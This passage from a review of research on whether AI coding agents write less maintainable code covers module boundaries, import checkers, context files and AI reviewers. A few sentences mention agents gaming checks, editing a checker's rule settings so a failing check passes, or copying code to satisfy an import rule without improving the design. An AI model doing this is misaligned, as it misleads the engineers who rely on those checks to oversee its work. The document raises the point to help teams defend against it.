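If agents leave code in a worse state than people do, the next person or agent to work on it should have more trouble. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a test of this. Four models attempted the same tasks on top of agent-written and human-written code, and their success rates were 1 to 13 percentage points lower on the agents' code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same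 experiment.

The researchers started from existing benchmarks in which an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real project. In each project, they emptied the functions relevant to the task, leaving only the signatures, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version if it passed the project's existing tests but didn't already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task twice, once on its own version and once on the original human one, with everything else in the project the same.

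Success rates were lower on the agents' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from professional codebases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the clearest exception. It did 6 points better on agent code in a benchmark of new features, but that comparison had only 16 tasks. Averaged over the models, the drop was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

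Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Differences in the first step's cyclomatic complexity and length didn't predict which version would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. When it had, the odds of success on only the human version were 1.83 times as high.

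For example, suppose a function in Data stops with an error if an e-mail has no date. An agent rewrites it to return an empty value instead. The signature stays the same, and the existing tests pass because none includes an undated e-mail. The next agent adds a feature to Train that assumes every record has a date, and the feature fails. The rewrite changed an informal part of Data's interface, the handling of missing dates, which a contract would have recorded.

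These changes explain only part of the gap, however. A language model acting as judge linked about a fifth of the failures it examined to one of these changes. The experiment may also favour the human code for reasons unrelated to maintainability. The projects' developers wrote the later tests with their own version in mind, so an agent's equally reasonable way of handling an error could fail those tests. The human versions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

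The chains were only two steps long, and the models are about a year old. The experiment also kept the function signatures and module boundaries that people had chosen, so it shows that an agent can make a project harder to extend without changing its visible structure.

### Architectural flaws in 151 Java projects

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied dependencies between the parts of real projects. They matched 74 open-source Java projects that had begun using coding agents, identified by context files such as CLAUDE.md or by commits that named an agent as co-author, with 77 similar projects that showed no such signs when selected. They analysed monthly versions of each project from six months before adoption to six months after, and compared how the two groups changed.

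A tool called Arcan counted four kinds of architectural flaw:

- packages or classes that depend on each other in a loop
- packages that depend on less stable ones
- components that many others use and that themselves use many others
- packages with too many responsibilities

The number of flaws in the projects that adopted agents rose by 1.1% relative to the others, which is indistinguishable from no change (95% confidence interval from about −8% to +11%). The amount of code rose by 12.8%, and the number of packages by 9.7%.

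Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the projects had more code but as many flaws as before. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore warn against reading the drop as an improvement in architecture. Dependencies on less stable packages may have risen by 5.8%, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of statistical tests they had run.

The result is encouraging for teams that rely on module boundaries. If agents regularly did what the second agent did with tidy_name(), new loops should have appeared, but they did not appear in noticeable numbers over six months. However, Arcan doesn't check code against the architecture its developers intended. It would find the loop between Data and Report, but not an Evaluate module that bypasses Train to use Data directly. The study also left out some of the largest projects because Arcan couldn't process them, and the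 measured effect on flaws per line was still growing in the sixth month. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend looking again after a year or more.

### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Opus 4.6, working mostly without people, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile a working version of Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

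Near the end, the agents began to break existing features often when they added new ones. Carlini responded by running the tests automatically on each change and enforcing the results more strictly, so that breakages wouldn't go unnoticed. This helped the agents check their changes, but when Carlini later tried to fix some of the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke something that had worked.

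Carlini attributes this to the project having nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. Boundary erosion, in which changes spread because modules have become entangled, could also explain it, but Carlini doesn't claim this and measured neither dependencies nor complexity. Compilers are also hard for anyone to extend, since each new language feature can interact with the existing ones. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini calls its quality reasonable but far below that of an expert Rust programmer's code.

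The account contains more direct evidence of drift. Agents frequently rewrote functions that existed elsewhere in the project, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design and improve its structure. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, and an agent could spend a long time finding its way around the project.

More recent work suggests that a project can continue for longer if agents inherit written boundaries. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system in which agents maintain projects through more than a thousand short sessions. Each directory has a contract, stored with its version history, that contains what the next agent needs to know about that part of the project. One of the paper's cases is also a compiler. The work shows that agents can keep such a project going,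 but it doesn't establish how much the contracts contributed.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. SlopCodeBench examines functions, Patel and colleagues test whether the next task succeeds, and Larsen and Moghaddam examine dependencies between packages and classes. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They cite a study of 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, in which complexity rose by 41%. Nobody has tested this suggestion by measuring both levels in the same projects, but it is consistent with the pipeline calculation, where the patch to Data's largest function raised the concentration but did not change the propagation cost.

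The code an agent starts with also matters. SlopCodeBench's agents begin with an empty folder, so they have no existing structure to follow when they add code. The Java projects were about six years old on average and had roughly 45,000 lines, so agents could follow the existing package structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares how agents' changes affect two architectures. Prompt wording changed the structure of only one of them, while an AI reviewer that considered whether the code in each part belonged together changed both.

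In the Java projects, human maintainers could also reject a change that spoiled the design, while the benchmark's agents had no reviewer. Finally, an average over all agents may not describe any of them well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in real projects, found that the agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

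For the e-mail team, these results suggest that agents will probably make the code inside Data, Train, Evaluate and Report worse before they entangle the four modules. That order does less harm to people who read only the boundaries between modules. But the evidence that boundaries stay intact comes from established projects with human maintainers, and a team that doesn't read the code inside its modules loses part of the protection those maintainers provide.

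### Limited context, local patching and passing tests

One reason researchers have proposed for why agents' code deteriorates is that an agent sees only a small part of the project at a time. According to *StateHarness* (2026), an agent experiences a task as a series of file reads, edits and test runs, but a change in one place can affect callers or documentation many steps later. This is a good explanation for the duplicated functions in the C compiler, since no agent could easily know everything in its 100,000 lines.

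Limited context explains the forge program less well. The agent wrote the same pair of branches for seven options in a single function, so it could already see all the repetition. A larger memory or a better project summary would not have given it any new information. Limited context is therefore more likely to matter for drift and boundary erosion, which involve distant parts of a system, than for complexity concentration.

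Another proposed cause is local patching, the habit of making each change at the nearest place where it will work. In a blog post on an earlier version of SlopCodeBench, Orlanski describes how agents attached each new command to the function that chooses what to run, until one such function, written by Opus 4.6, had 1,122 lines. GPT-5.3 Codex similarly worked around an interface it had designed itself. In the code-search problem, it gave its two search methods a common output format so that one piece of code could process the results of both. When it had to add a third method, it set the shared variable to an empty value and wrote separate code to bypass it.

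The term "patching" describes what agents do but doesn't fully explain why they do it. Patching isn't always a mistake. A small change in one place is easy to review and undo, and it can't create a forbidden dependency if it uses only what is already there. Local patching may be one reason the Java projects gained so few new loops. It becomes risky when the nearest solution is in another module, as tidy_name() was for the agent working on Data.

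The remaining explanation is that agents learn to pass tests and aren't rewarded for structure. Developers train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests, and a test that only runs the program can't distinguish the patched version of Data from the one with a separate function. The effect of SlopCodeBench's prompts is consistent with this. The basic prompt tells the agent that it only needs to produce a working program, and agents wrote much less concentrated code when another prompt asked for more. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also wrote less concentrated code at higher effort, which suggests that agents often stop improving code once it seems to work.

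But none of these studies compared models trained with different rewards, so the role of training is still a guess. Structure and correctness may also compete for an agent's effort, since GPT 5.5 solved fewer checkpoints when prompted to write cleaner code. Ghimire and Damian cite a controlled study in which agents' test pass rate fell by an average of 27 percentage points when a task added structural requirements such as fixed layers.

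If agents work towards passing tests, a team can add tests that check the structure. The pipeline's usual tests would all pass after Data imported tidy_name() from Report, because the names would be tidy and the score correct. A test that fails whenever Data imports Report would stop that change, and the agent would have to put the function somewhere else.

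## Instructions, automatic checks and reviews that hold boundaries in place

A team has three ways to keep agents inside module boundaries. It can write the rules in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of each session. It can run a program that rejects changes that break the rules. It can also have a person or another agent review each change. Instructions take the least effort, but an agent can overlook them. A program checks every change the same way but detects only some kinds of connection between modules. A reviewer can notice any kind of connection but may miss even an obvious one.

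### Checking one import

Suppose the team wants to enforce "Data must not import Report", and an agent has added this line to the file data/load.py:

`from report.names import tidy_name`

An import checker deals with it in five steps:

1. Before the first check, someone translates the rule into folders. Files in data/ belong to Data, files in report/ belong to Report, and no file in data/ may import a file in report/.
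2. The checker reads the source files in data/, without running them, and lists their import statements.
3. It works out which file each import refers to. Here, report.names means the file report/names.py, which belongs to Report.
4. It compares each import with the rule. This one goes from Data to Report, so the check fails and prints the file name and line number.
5. The system that stores the team's code refuses to merge the change until the check passes.

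The agent then has to move tidy_name() to a shared module. Tools such as ArchUnit (for Java) let a team write rules like this as ordinary tests.

Working out what an import refers to can be hard, because projects use abbreviations, relative paths and package names that differ from their folder names. Ghimire and Damian, whose checker handles eleven families of programming languages, cite a benchmark in which ten such tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code.

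Translating a rule into folders also causes mistakes. Ghimire and Damian's checker reported that 51 rules were already broken when written, but human reviewers rejected 18 of these reports. Most of the false alarms arose because the translated rule didn't match the original sentence or left out an exception.

The checker also needs a record of which module each file belongs to. Suppose an agent creates a folder called helpers/, whose code imports Report, and then makes Data import helpers. Neither import matches the forbidden pair, yet Data now depends on Report. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), which describes a system for repairing code under architectural rules, treats a check as potentially invalid if any module has no assigned place in the architecture. A person would then have to decide where helpers/ belongs and what it may use.

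### Connections that imports don't show

Modules can depend on each other without an import statement:

| Connection | Does an import checker detect it? |
|---|---|
| Data imports tidy_name() from Report | Yes |
| Data loads Report by name while the program is running | Usually not |
| Evaluate opens the file in which Data keeps the held-out e-mails | No |
| Report contains its own copy of a number that Data decides | No |
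| Data reads a database table that Report writes | No |

A copied number can be hard to notice. Suppose Report prints a margin of error next to the score, and an agent has typed the number of held-out e-mails, 2,000, into Report's code to calculate it. For a score of 90%, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points either way. If Data later holds out only 1,000 e-mails, the true margin rises to about 1.9 points, but Report still prints 1.3, and no import has changed.

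Code can obey a rule against importing a module but defeat the rule's purpose by depending on that module through a database table. Suppose readers can correct topic names on the report page, and Report saves their corrections in a table. An agent then makes Data read that table so that new e-mails get the corrected names. Data will now fail if Report renames a column, even though Data doesn't import Report.

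The agent instructions for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbid using one component's storage keys, the names under which it saves its data, to change another component. Sharma (2026) points out in *ContextCov* that a checker can't tell from file locations or imports whether code follows this rule, because it has to understand what the code is for. Sharma's system uses a language model to judge such cases. Because the judgement may be wrong, the system prints a warning instead of blocking the change.

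Teams can make some of these connections easier to detect by restricting use of the libraries that create them. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, 58 limit which parts of a project may use an external library. If only Data may import the database library, the check fails when Report imports it to create its table.

Files are harder to control this way, since Python code can open a file without importing anything. The team could run each module with permission to read only its own files. It could also have Data save the held-out e-mails under a new name in every run, so any module that relies on an old name soon fails. Randomising the order of a HashMap works much the same way.

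### What teams tell their agents

Agents need some guidance about architecture. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which language models wrote tightly coupled code when they had no such guidance. This guidance usually goes in context files. Ghimire and Damian examined 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects to see whether the code matched the text.

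The files are reliable about where code is located. Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the folder and file paths in them are wrong. When moving code made a statement outdated, someone corrected or removed the statement in 61% of cases, usually in the commit that moved the code.

Dependency rules were much less accurate. A keyword search produced 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the rules and translated them into rules about folders, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. A program could check only about half of the 357 sentences that stated a rule, partly because others named parts of the system that didn't match any folder. This left 184 separate rules in 115 projects.

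Human review confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. The true share is probably higher, because the checker missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that it had reported as intact. Nearly all the rules that started out broken stayed broken until the study ended.

For 26 of the 33 rules, every offending import was older than the project's first context file, so agents ignoring their instructions can't explain most of these cases. Many of the rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants. One project told agents not to import a certain Go package in its business code, although that code already imported it in 107 places.

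A rule can be useful even while existing code breaks it. Another project's file told agents not to import an interface component library because the team was removing it. The number of forbidden imports fell from 132 to 74 over the study period. But an agent that reads a rule and then sees a hundred exceptions has to decide whether to follow the rule or the existing code. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns it finds in existing code, including bad ones. Ghimire and Damian propose an experiment on what agents do when the written rules and the code conflict. They also advise teams to mark which rules are goals and to list the known exceptions.

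They also looked for new violations in 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule. Human review confirmed 14:

| Commits | Number | New violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With visible traces of an agent | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Others | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The difference isn't statistically significant. Within the same project, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable answer would need about 54,000 commits. Some of the "other" commits probably came from agents that left no trace, which would make any difference look smaller.

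Both rates are low, which is good news for a team that relies on written rules, but the study doesn't show that the instructions caused the low rates. Some projects also enforced their rules with automatic checks, and many commits may have had no reason to cross a boundary. The count covers only imports, so it would not include an agent reading another module's file or table. Ghimire and Damian also cite research in which agents followed their context files less closely as a session went on.

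### What structural requirements cost

Obeying structural rules may also make agents less likely to produce a working program. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured this effect by asking agents to build the same web service many times under increasingly strict requirements.

The service stores articles, comments and user profiles, and offers 19 operations on them. Every task used the same specification and the same 291 automatic checks. Beyond that, the easiest tasks required only a particular web framework, the library on which the agent had to build. Harder ones could also require code in four layers with dependencies in only one direction, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), which translates between a program's objects and database rows.

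Eight of the agent-model combinations passed more than half of the checks on the easiest tasks. Their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the easiest tasks to the hardest, with individual drops of 13.6 to 45.5 points. Dente and colleagues still reported an average drop of 30 points in the version they presented at a conference in October 2026. Ghimire and Damian cite the same study but give the drop as 27 points.

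Most of the drop came from the database requirement. To isolate each requirement, the researchers compared pairs of tasks that differed in nothing else:

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| Four layers with one-way dependencies | −9.1 points |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| SQLAlchemy, an ORM for Python | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize, an ORM for Node.js | −0.6 points |

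The layering requirement, which most resembles a module boundary, lowered scores by about 9 points. A prescribed database may lower scores more because it adds work that an agent could otherwise avoid, such as writing queries in a particular dialect. Faulty queries and database errors were the most common causes of failure in the two models whose mistakes the researchers classified.

The agents usually built the structure they were asked for. A run scored zero if it broke a structural requirement, but removing this penalty raised no combination's score by more than 2.7 points. Programs that failed usually had the right layers but behaved incorrectly. So if the e-mail team adds structural rules, it will also need good tests of behaviour.

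More detailed prompts didn't always make the task harder. GPT-5.2 passed 78% of the checks on the easiest tasks and 27% when it had to use the layers and PostgreSQL. It passed 48% when the prompt also prescribed an ORM, perhaps because the ORM made it clearer how the code was expected to handle data.

The models in the study are about a year old or older, so current ones may lose less. *ANCHOR* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well agents follow engineering requirements in real repositories, found that compliance with individual requirements didn't fall steadily as more of them were linked together. Agents had more trouble with requirements that had to be met in a certain order. A dependency rule doesn't involve an order, so it may be one of the easier instructions to follow.

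### Turning instructions into checks

Sharma's experiment directly compares instructions with checks. ContextCov uses language models to turn the sentences in a project's context file into small programs. Some block forbidden commands, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others examine dependencies between modules. When an agent breaks a rule, it immediately receives a message that names the rule and often suggests a repair.

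The test used 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. Agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints with the automatic checks, compared with 67.0% with only the written instructions. A third method, in which a language model reflected on whether the work followed the instructions, reached 50.3%. The checks didn't reduce the agents' success at the tasks. These figures combine architectural rules with rules about commands and coding style, so the benefit for module boundaries alone could be larger or smaller.

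OpenAI moved from instructions to checks in the million-line product that Lopopolo describes. The project began in August 2025 with an empty repository, three engineers and a ban on handwritten code. At first, the team put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. It left less room in the agents' context for the task and the code, agents missed important rules among the unimportant ones, and nobody kept it up to date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents.

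The architecture itself is strict. The product consists of business areas, such as its settings, and the code in each area has a fixed series of layers:

Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login, must enter through a single interface called Providers. The team enforces both rules with structural tests and linters, programs that inspect code without running it. Codex wrote the linters too.

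The linters' error messages also contain repair instructions for the agent. In the e-mail pipeline, a basic checker might print "data/load.py, line 12: forbidden import". A message in OpenAI's style would add that functions needed by both Data and Report belong in the shared module. The agent then gets the instruction when it needs it and doesn't have to remember it from the start of the session. The agent should also be less likely to repair the fault badly, for example by copying tidy_name() into Data.

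Linters didn't prevent every kind of decline. Codex copied the weaker patterns in its own code, so the team spent every Friday cleaning up, but couldn't keep pace with the agents. The engineers then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared packages instead of writing the same helper function again. Background agents now search the code for violations of these principles and propose fixes. A person can review most of the fixes in under a minute, and the system merges them automatically.

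The principle about shared packages addresses drift. An import checker would have accepted tidy_name() when an agent first wrote it in Report, but a regular clean-up might have moved it to a shared module before another agent imported it into Data.

This case shows that a team can build and use a large product under these rules, but it is weak evidence that the rules kept the architecture sound. Lopopolo gives no counts of violations or failures and no comparison with a similar project built without the linters. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI-written code is maintainable. Böckeler also finds that the account covers code quality but not how the team verifies what the product does.

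According to a later interview with Lopopolo, summarised in Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a person approves or rejects the changes that the clean-up agents propose, and the agents use those decisions in their next search. Tessl, which sells tools for AI development, also reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week as newer models arrived. The lower number is probably a daily rate, as in Lopopolo's own post, because three engineers at 3.5 a week would have produced about 230 pull requests in five months, and the team merged roughly 1,500. If so, output rose about fourfold.

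In February, Lopopolo left open the question of how the architecture of such a system holds up over years. The interview doesn't answer it, and the product is still less than a year and a half old.

### Sixty changes with and without a reviewer

Linters and import checkers need someone to state a rule in advance, whereas a reviewer can judge whether a change suits the design. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, by Daniel Sagenschneider, compares an AI reviewer with four other ways of working. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, which makes one of the two frameworks in the experiment.

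Sagenschneider gave Opus 4.8 sixty change requests, one after another, for a program that manages a veterinary clinic. Each request added or revised a rule about registering a pet owner, such as how to store a telephone number. The agent started a new session for each request and never saw the tests. Sagenschneider used two versions of the program. In the version built with Spring, a widely used Java framework, the agent can add a rule as another statement in an existing function. In the OfficeFloor version, a configuration file connects many small functions, and a new rule normally requires a new function and a new connection.

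The agent worked under five conditions:

- It received only the change request.
- The prompt also asked for well-structured code.
- An automatic quality check sent poorly structured changes back for one round of improvement.
- The prompt contained the formula that the quality check uses to score structure.
- A second agent reviewed the structure of each change, and the first agent then revised it.

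Sagenschneider ran all sixty changes ten times for each version and condition, which makes 6,000 implementations.

The total complexity of the finished programs was similar throughout, but its location varied. In the Spring version, each of the four additions changed where the agent put the code. The OfficeFloor version barely responded to the prompts or the quality check. Only the reviewer changed it noticeably, and it made the code more concentrated:

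| | Spring, request only | Spring, with formula | OfficeFloor, request only | OfficeFloor, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all changes in the most-changed file | 34.4% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of complexity in the most complex file | 19.7% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

Sagenschneider's explanation is that OfficeFloor's design already determines where a new rule goes, so asking for separate functions in the prompt changes little. But a reviewer can propose other changes, such as merging two existing functions. If the e-mail team made its architecture equally specific, prompt wording might matter less, but an AI reviewer could still reshape the code in ways the team hadn't planned.

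More concentrated code isn't necessarily worse. Changes to the Spring version cost 15 cents less on average and took 48 seconds less. A new agent that read the finished programs also recovered slightly more of the sixty rules from the Spring version. These results are unfavorable to the framework Sagenschneider's company makes, which is a reason to trust the report.

The additions had a clearer effect on correctness, mostly a bad one. The table shows how often, over the last twelve changes, the program passed every test introduced so far:

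| Condition | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 26.7% | 32.5% |
| Prompt for well-structured code | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Automatic quality check | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Structural formula in the prompt | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| AI reviewer | 3.3% | 12.5% |

The agent implemented the newest rule correctly at least 98% of the time under every condition, but it failed the stricter measure because it broke older rules. If change 35 broke a rule from change 20 and nobody repaired it, the program failed from then on. Individual runs tended to score either near zero or fairly high, so ten runs aren't enough to rank the conditions exactly. Excluding two tests that the specification didn't clearly justify raised most of the scores but left them low.

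The reviewer saw the change request and the changed lines, but not the tests. Its job was to improve structure, and it had no list of earlier rules to protect. A real team would run its old tests after each change and send failures back to the agent, which should prevent much of this damage. Still, a team shouldn't expect a review of structure to protect behaviour.

The experiment used one model, one kind of reviewer and one program for each framework. It provides little evidence about boundary erosion because it did not forbid any dependencies that the agent could have added. It mainly measured how the code was spread across files. Propagation cost did not change enough in either version to show a reliable difference between them.

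An AI reviewer could check boundaries better if it had the team's dependency rules and interface pages. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which language models were good at detecting violations of recorded design decisions, provided the decision was visible in the code. Such a reviewer might recognise that the number 2,000 in Report comes from Data, which an import checker can't do. It would probably miss some violations and raise some false alarms, so it makes more sense as an addition to the checker than as a replacement.

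### When the rule is the mistake

Enforced rules can preserve a bad design. An import checker shows whether the code follows the team's architecture, but not whether the architecture is good. *ArchGuard-APR* makes the same point about its own rules, which depend on human judgement about where the boundaries belong.

Suppose the e-mail team allows Report to use only Evaluate, and then wants Report to show the full text of wrongly labelled e-mails, which is in Data. To obey the rule, an agent could pass the text through Train and Evaluate, but this would widen both interfaces for a feature that neither module needs. Letting Report use Data directly might be better, and it wouldn't raise the propagation cost, because Report already depends on Data indirectly.

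The usual reply is that a person can change the rule openly. The rule is a line in a version-controlled file, so the team can add "Report may use Data" in a separate change, give the reason and update the interface pages. This takes a few minutes, and everyone who relies on the list of dependencies can see the change. If an agent adds the connection without permission, the design also changes, but the team's understanding of it becomes wrong.

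This reply works only if agents can't loosen the rules themselves. An agent that edits the checker's settings can make a failing check pass without changing the import, so the team has to require human approval for any change to the rule file. OpenAI's approach doesn't provide this protection by itself, because agents there write the linters and may merge their own changes, and human review is optional.

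People can also loosen rules too easily. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the architecture model instead of the code. Changing the model sometimes corrects a bad rule and sometimes only removes the warning, so the reason for each change matters as much as the approval.

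When a rule describes a goal the code doesn't yet meet, the team can record the existing violations and block only new ones. The project with 107 forbidden imports could keep those and reject any new ones. The list of exceptions should then shrink over time, and the agent no longer has to guess whether the rule applies to the code it writes.

Another risk of strict rules is that agents may satisfy the check without improving the design. When the Spring agents received the structural formula, the average number of classes that the framework runs automatically, without a visible call in the code, rose from 3 to 11. Some of the program's logic had moved out of the ordinary chain of function calls, where people and tools would normally look for it. Similarly, an agent that can't import tidy_name() from Report might paste a copy into Data, and the import check would pass.

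## What a person can understand from the boundaries alone

If the checks work and the code of all four modules stays within its boundaries, a team member who has read the interface pages but none of the code knows what each module is required to do and how the modules connect. Whether this boundary-level understanding is enough depends on what they have to do next.

Pocock, in *How To Make Codebases AI Agents Love*, recommends working this way. In Pocock's "grey box" modules, people design the interface, AI writes the code behind it, and tests fix the module's behaviour. People may look inside to improve the speed or the style, but as long as the tests pass they don't have to. The case for such modules has four premises:

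1. The interface pages contain what the reader needs to know.
2. The pages describe the code accurately.
3. There are few enough of them for a person to keep in mind.
4. When something fails, a person can still go inside a module and understand it.

There seems to be no controlled study of people who read only the interfaces of AI-written code, so the evidence for these premises is indirect.

### What the interface pages can answer

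The pages serve some tasks much better than others:

| Task | Example from the e-mail pipeline | Are the pages enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting use | What does Evaluate return if the held-out group is empty? | Yes, if the page covers the case |
| Planning a change | Which modules must change so that Report can show how confident the model was? | Yes, but not for estimating the work |
| Assigning blame | A record is in both groups. Which module is at fault? | Yes, if the failure breaks a stated promise |
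| Diagnosing a fault inside a module | Why does the new model label so many e-mails wrongly? | No |
| Judging performance | Why does the evaluation take three hours? | Rarely |

The reader can see on Train's page that the model returns only a topic, so the planned change requires edits to Train, Evaluate and Report, but not to Data. The page can't show how hard it would be to get a confidence value out of the model, because that depends on the type of model, which Train hides.

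Contracts can show which module is at fault only when a module has violated its contract. Suppose the score falls overnight from 90% to 55% because an agent made Train faster by using only the first 20 words of each e-mail. Data's two groups still satisfy its contract, and Evaluate has counted correctly. Train's contract requires a trained model but doesn't say how good it must be, so Train hasn't violated its contract either. The team could add a minimum score to Train's contract so that a similar drop could be traced to Train, but someone would still have to look inside the module to find out what was wrong.

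A program's slowness is hard to explain from its interfaces because the cause is often a combination of two hidden details. If the model takes five seconds to load, and Evaluate reloads it for each of the 2,000 held-out e-mails, loading alone takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, even though both modules return correct results. LaToza's *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs* singles out performance as a quality for which supposedly hidden details still matter.

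LaToza's lecture also includes a catalogue of 371 questions about code that developers found hard to answer, from a 2010 study with Brad Myers. Only 33 of them (9%) concern contracts, dependencies or architecture, the topics that interface pages cover best. The largest group, with 42 questions, is about reasons, such as why someone wrote the code one way and not another. Another 26 are about debugging and 16 about performance.

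Interfaces probably answer much more than 9% of developers' questions, though, because the study collected hard questions and would have left out any that a good interface answers at once. Good boundaries also make some of the hard questions easier. In the longest investigation among LaToza's examples, a developer spent 83 minutes trying to find out how the code changed a certain data structure. If one module hides that structure, the developer can search only that module.

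Reading the code isn't always the better way to understand it. In another study that LaToza describes, less experienced developers spent ten minutes or more on one function and could then recount its steps. An experienced developer saw within a minute that it was "just updating a cache", that is, refreshing a stored copy of some results. A good interface page would tell every reader the same thing.

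*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to having people read only the boundaries. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to make three successive changes to a project. Half had only a chat window. The others also had a graph of the project's modules, which a language model drew and updated after each change. The graph showed what each module did and how the modules worked together, rather than which files they were in.

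Both groups scored 44 points in total on a test of how well they understood the project, but the graph group earned 37 for relationships between parts and 7 for where things were in the code, while the chat group earned 27 and 17. This fits the table above, since knowing how modules connect helps with planning a change, and knowing where things are helps with finding a fault. But each group had only eight people, and everyone could also open the code. The graph group trusted the agent less, which is an improvement only if the chat group trusted it too much.

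### Accurate pages, and not too many

Someone who never opens the code can't tell when a page is wrong. Some of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked were already false when they were written. A page can also become wrong while the interface looks the same. For example, the agents that Patel and colleagues studied changed how a function handled errors but kept its signature.

Small inaccuracies matter more when a conclusion depends on several pages. To conclude that Evaluate scores the model only on new e-mails, a reader has to rely on one statement each from the Data, Train and Evaluate pages. If each statement had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all three would be true only 73% of the time. The team can raise these odds with assertions, tests and import checks, and should start with the statements that its most important conclusions depend on.

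Pocock expects a person to keep "seven or eight chunks" in mind instead of hundreds of interrelated modules. Pocock gives no evidence for the number, but Chou and colleagues chose a similar limit, asking their model to draw no more than eight modules. The e-mail pipeline is well below that limit, but large systems far exceed it. For example, the bank Monzo had more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them, according to *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders* (Jackson, 2026).

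Dividing those services into eight groups would give a reader eight pages, each summarising the guarantees of nearly 190 services. This helps only if most dependencies stay within a group. Otherwise the pages would leave out connections the reader needs.

A team can also divide the pages among its members. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that software development never required any one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding for the team to make changes safely. So there can be more pages than one person can remember. But some conclusions depend on several modules, and at least one person has to know the pages for all of them. If one colleague knows only Data and another knows only Evaluate, neither can tell whether the score comes from new e-mails.

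### Going inside a module

Opinions differ on whether people need to be able to read the code behind an interface. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that, besides having clear boundaries, people must be able to go into a piece of code and understand exactly what it does. OpenAI's team, whose product runs to a million lines, accepts code that is legible mainly to future agents, so an agent usually has to find the fault when something breaks.

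Many programmers now call the loss of understanding "cognitive debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, not having read Train's code creates no debt as long as nobody's work requires understanding it. The debt appears when Train fails and someone has to repair it.

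Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. A common worry in these sources is that the debt stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. The review collects experiences and opinions and doesn't estimate how common such cases are. One remedy it suggests is close to grey boxes. The developer writes the function signatures, types and interfaces, and AI fills in the rest.

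InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) similarly reports that the main bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sponsored the survey, sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it benefits from that conclusion.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of the cost. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 people three small programming tasks in Java. Each person solved one task alone and one with a language model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in the finished code, and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them:

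| | Wrote the code alone | Wrote it with the model | Had read only the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
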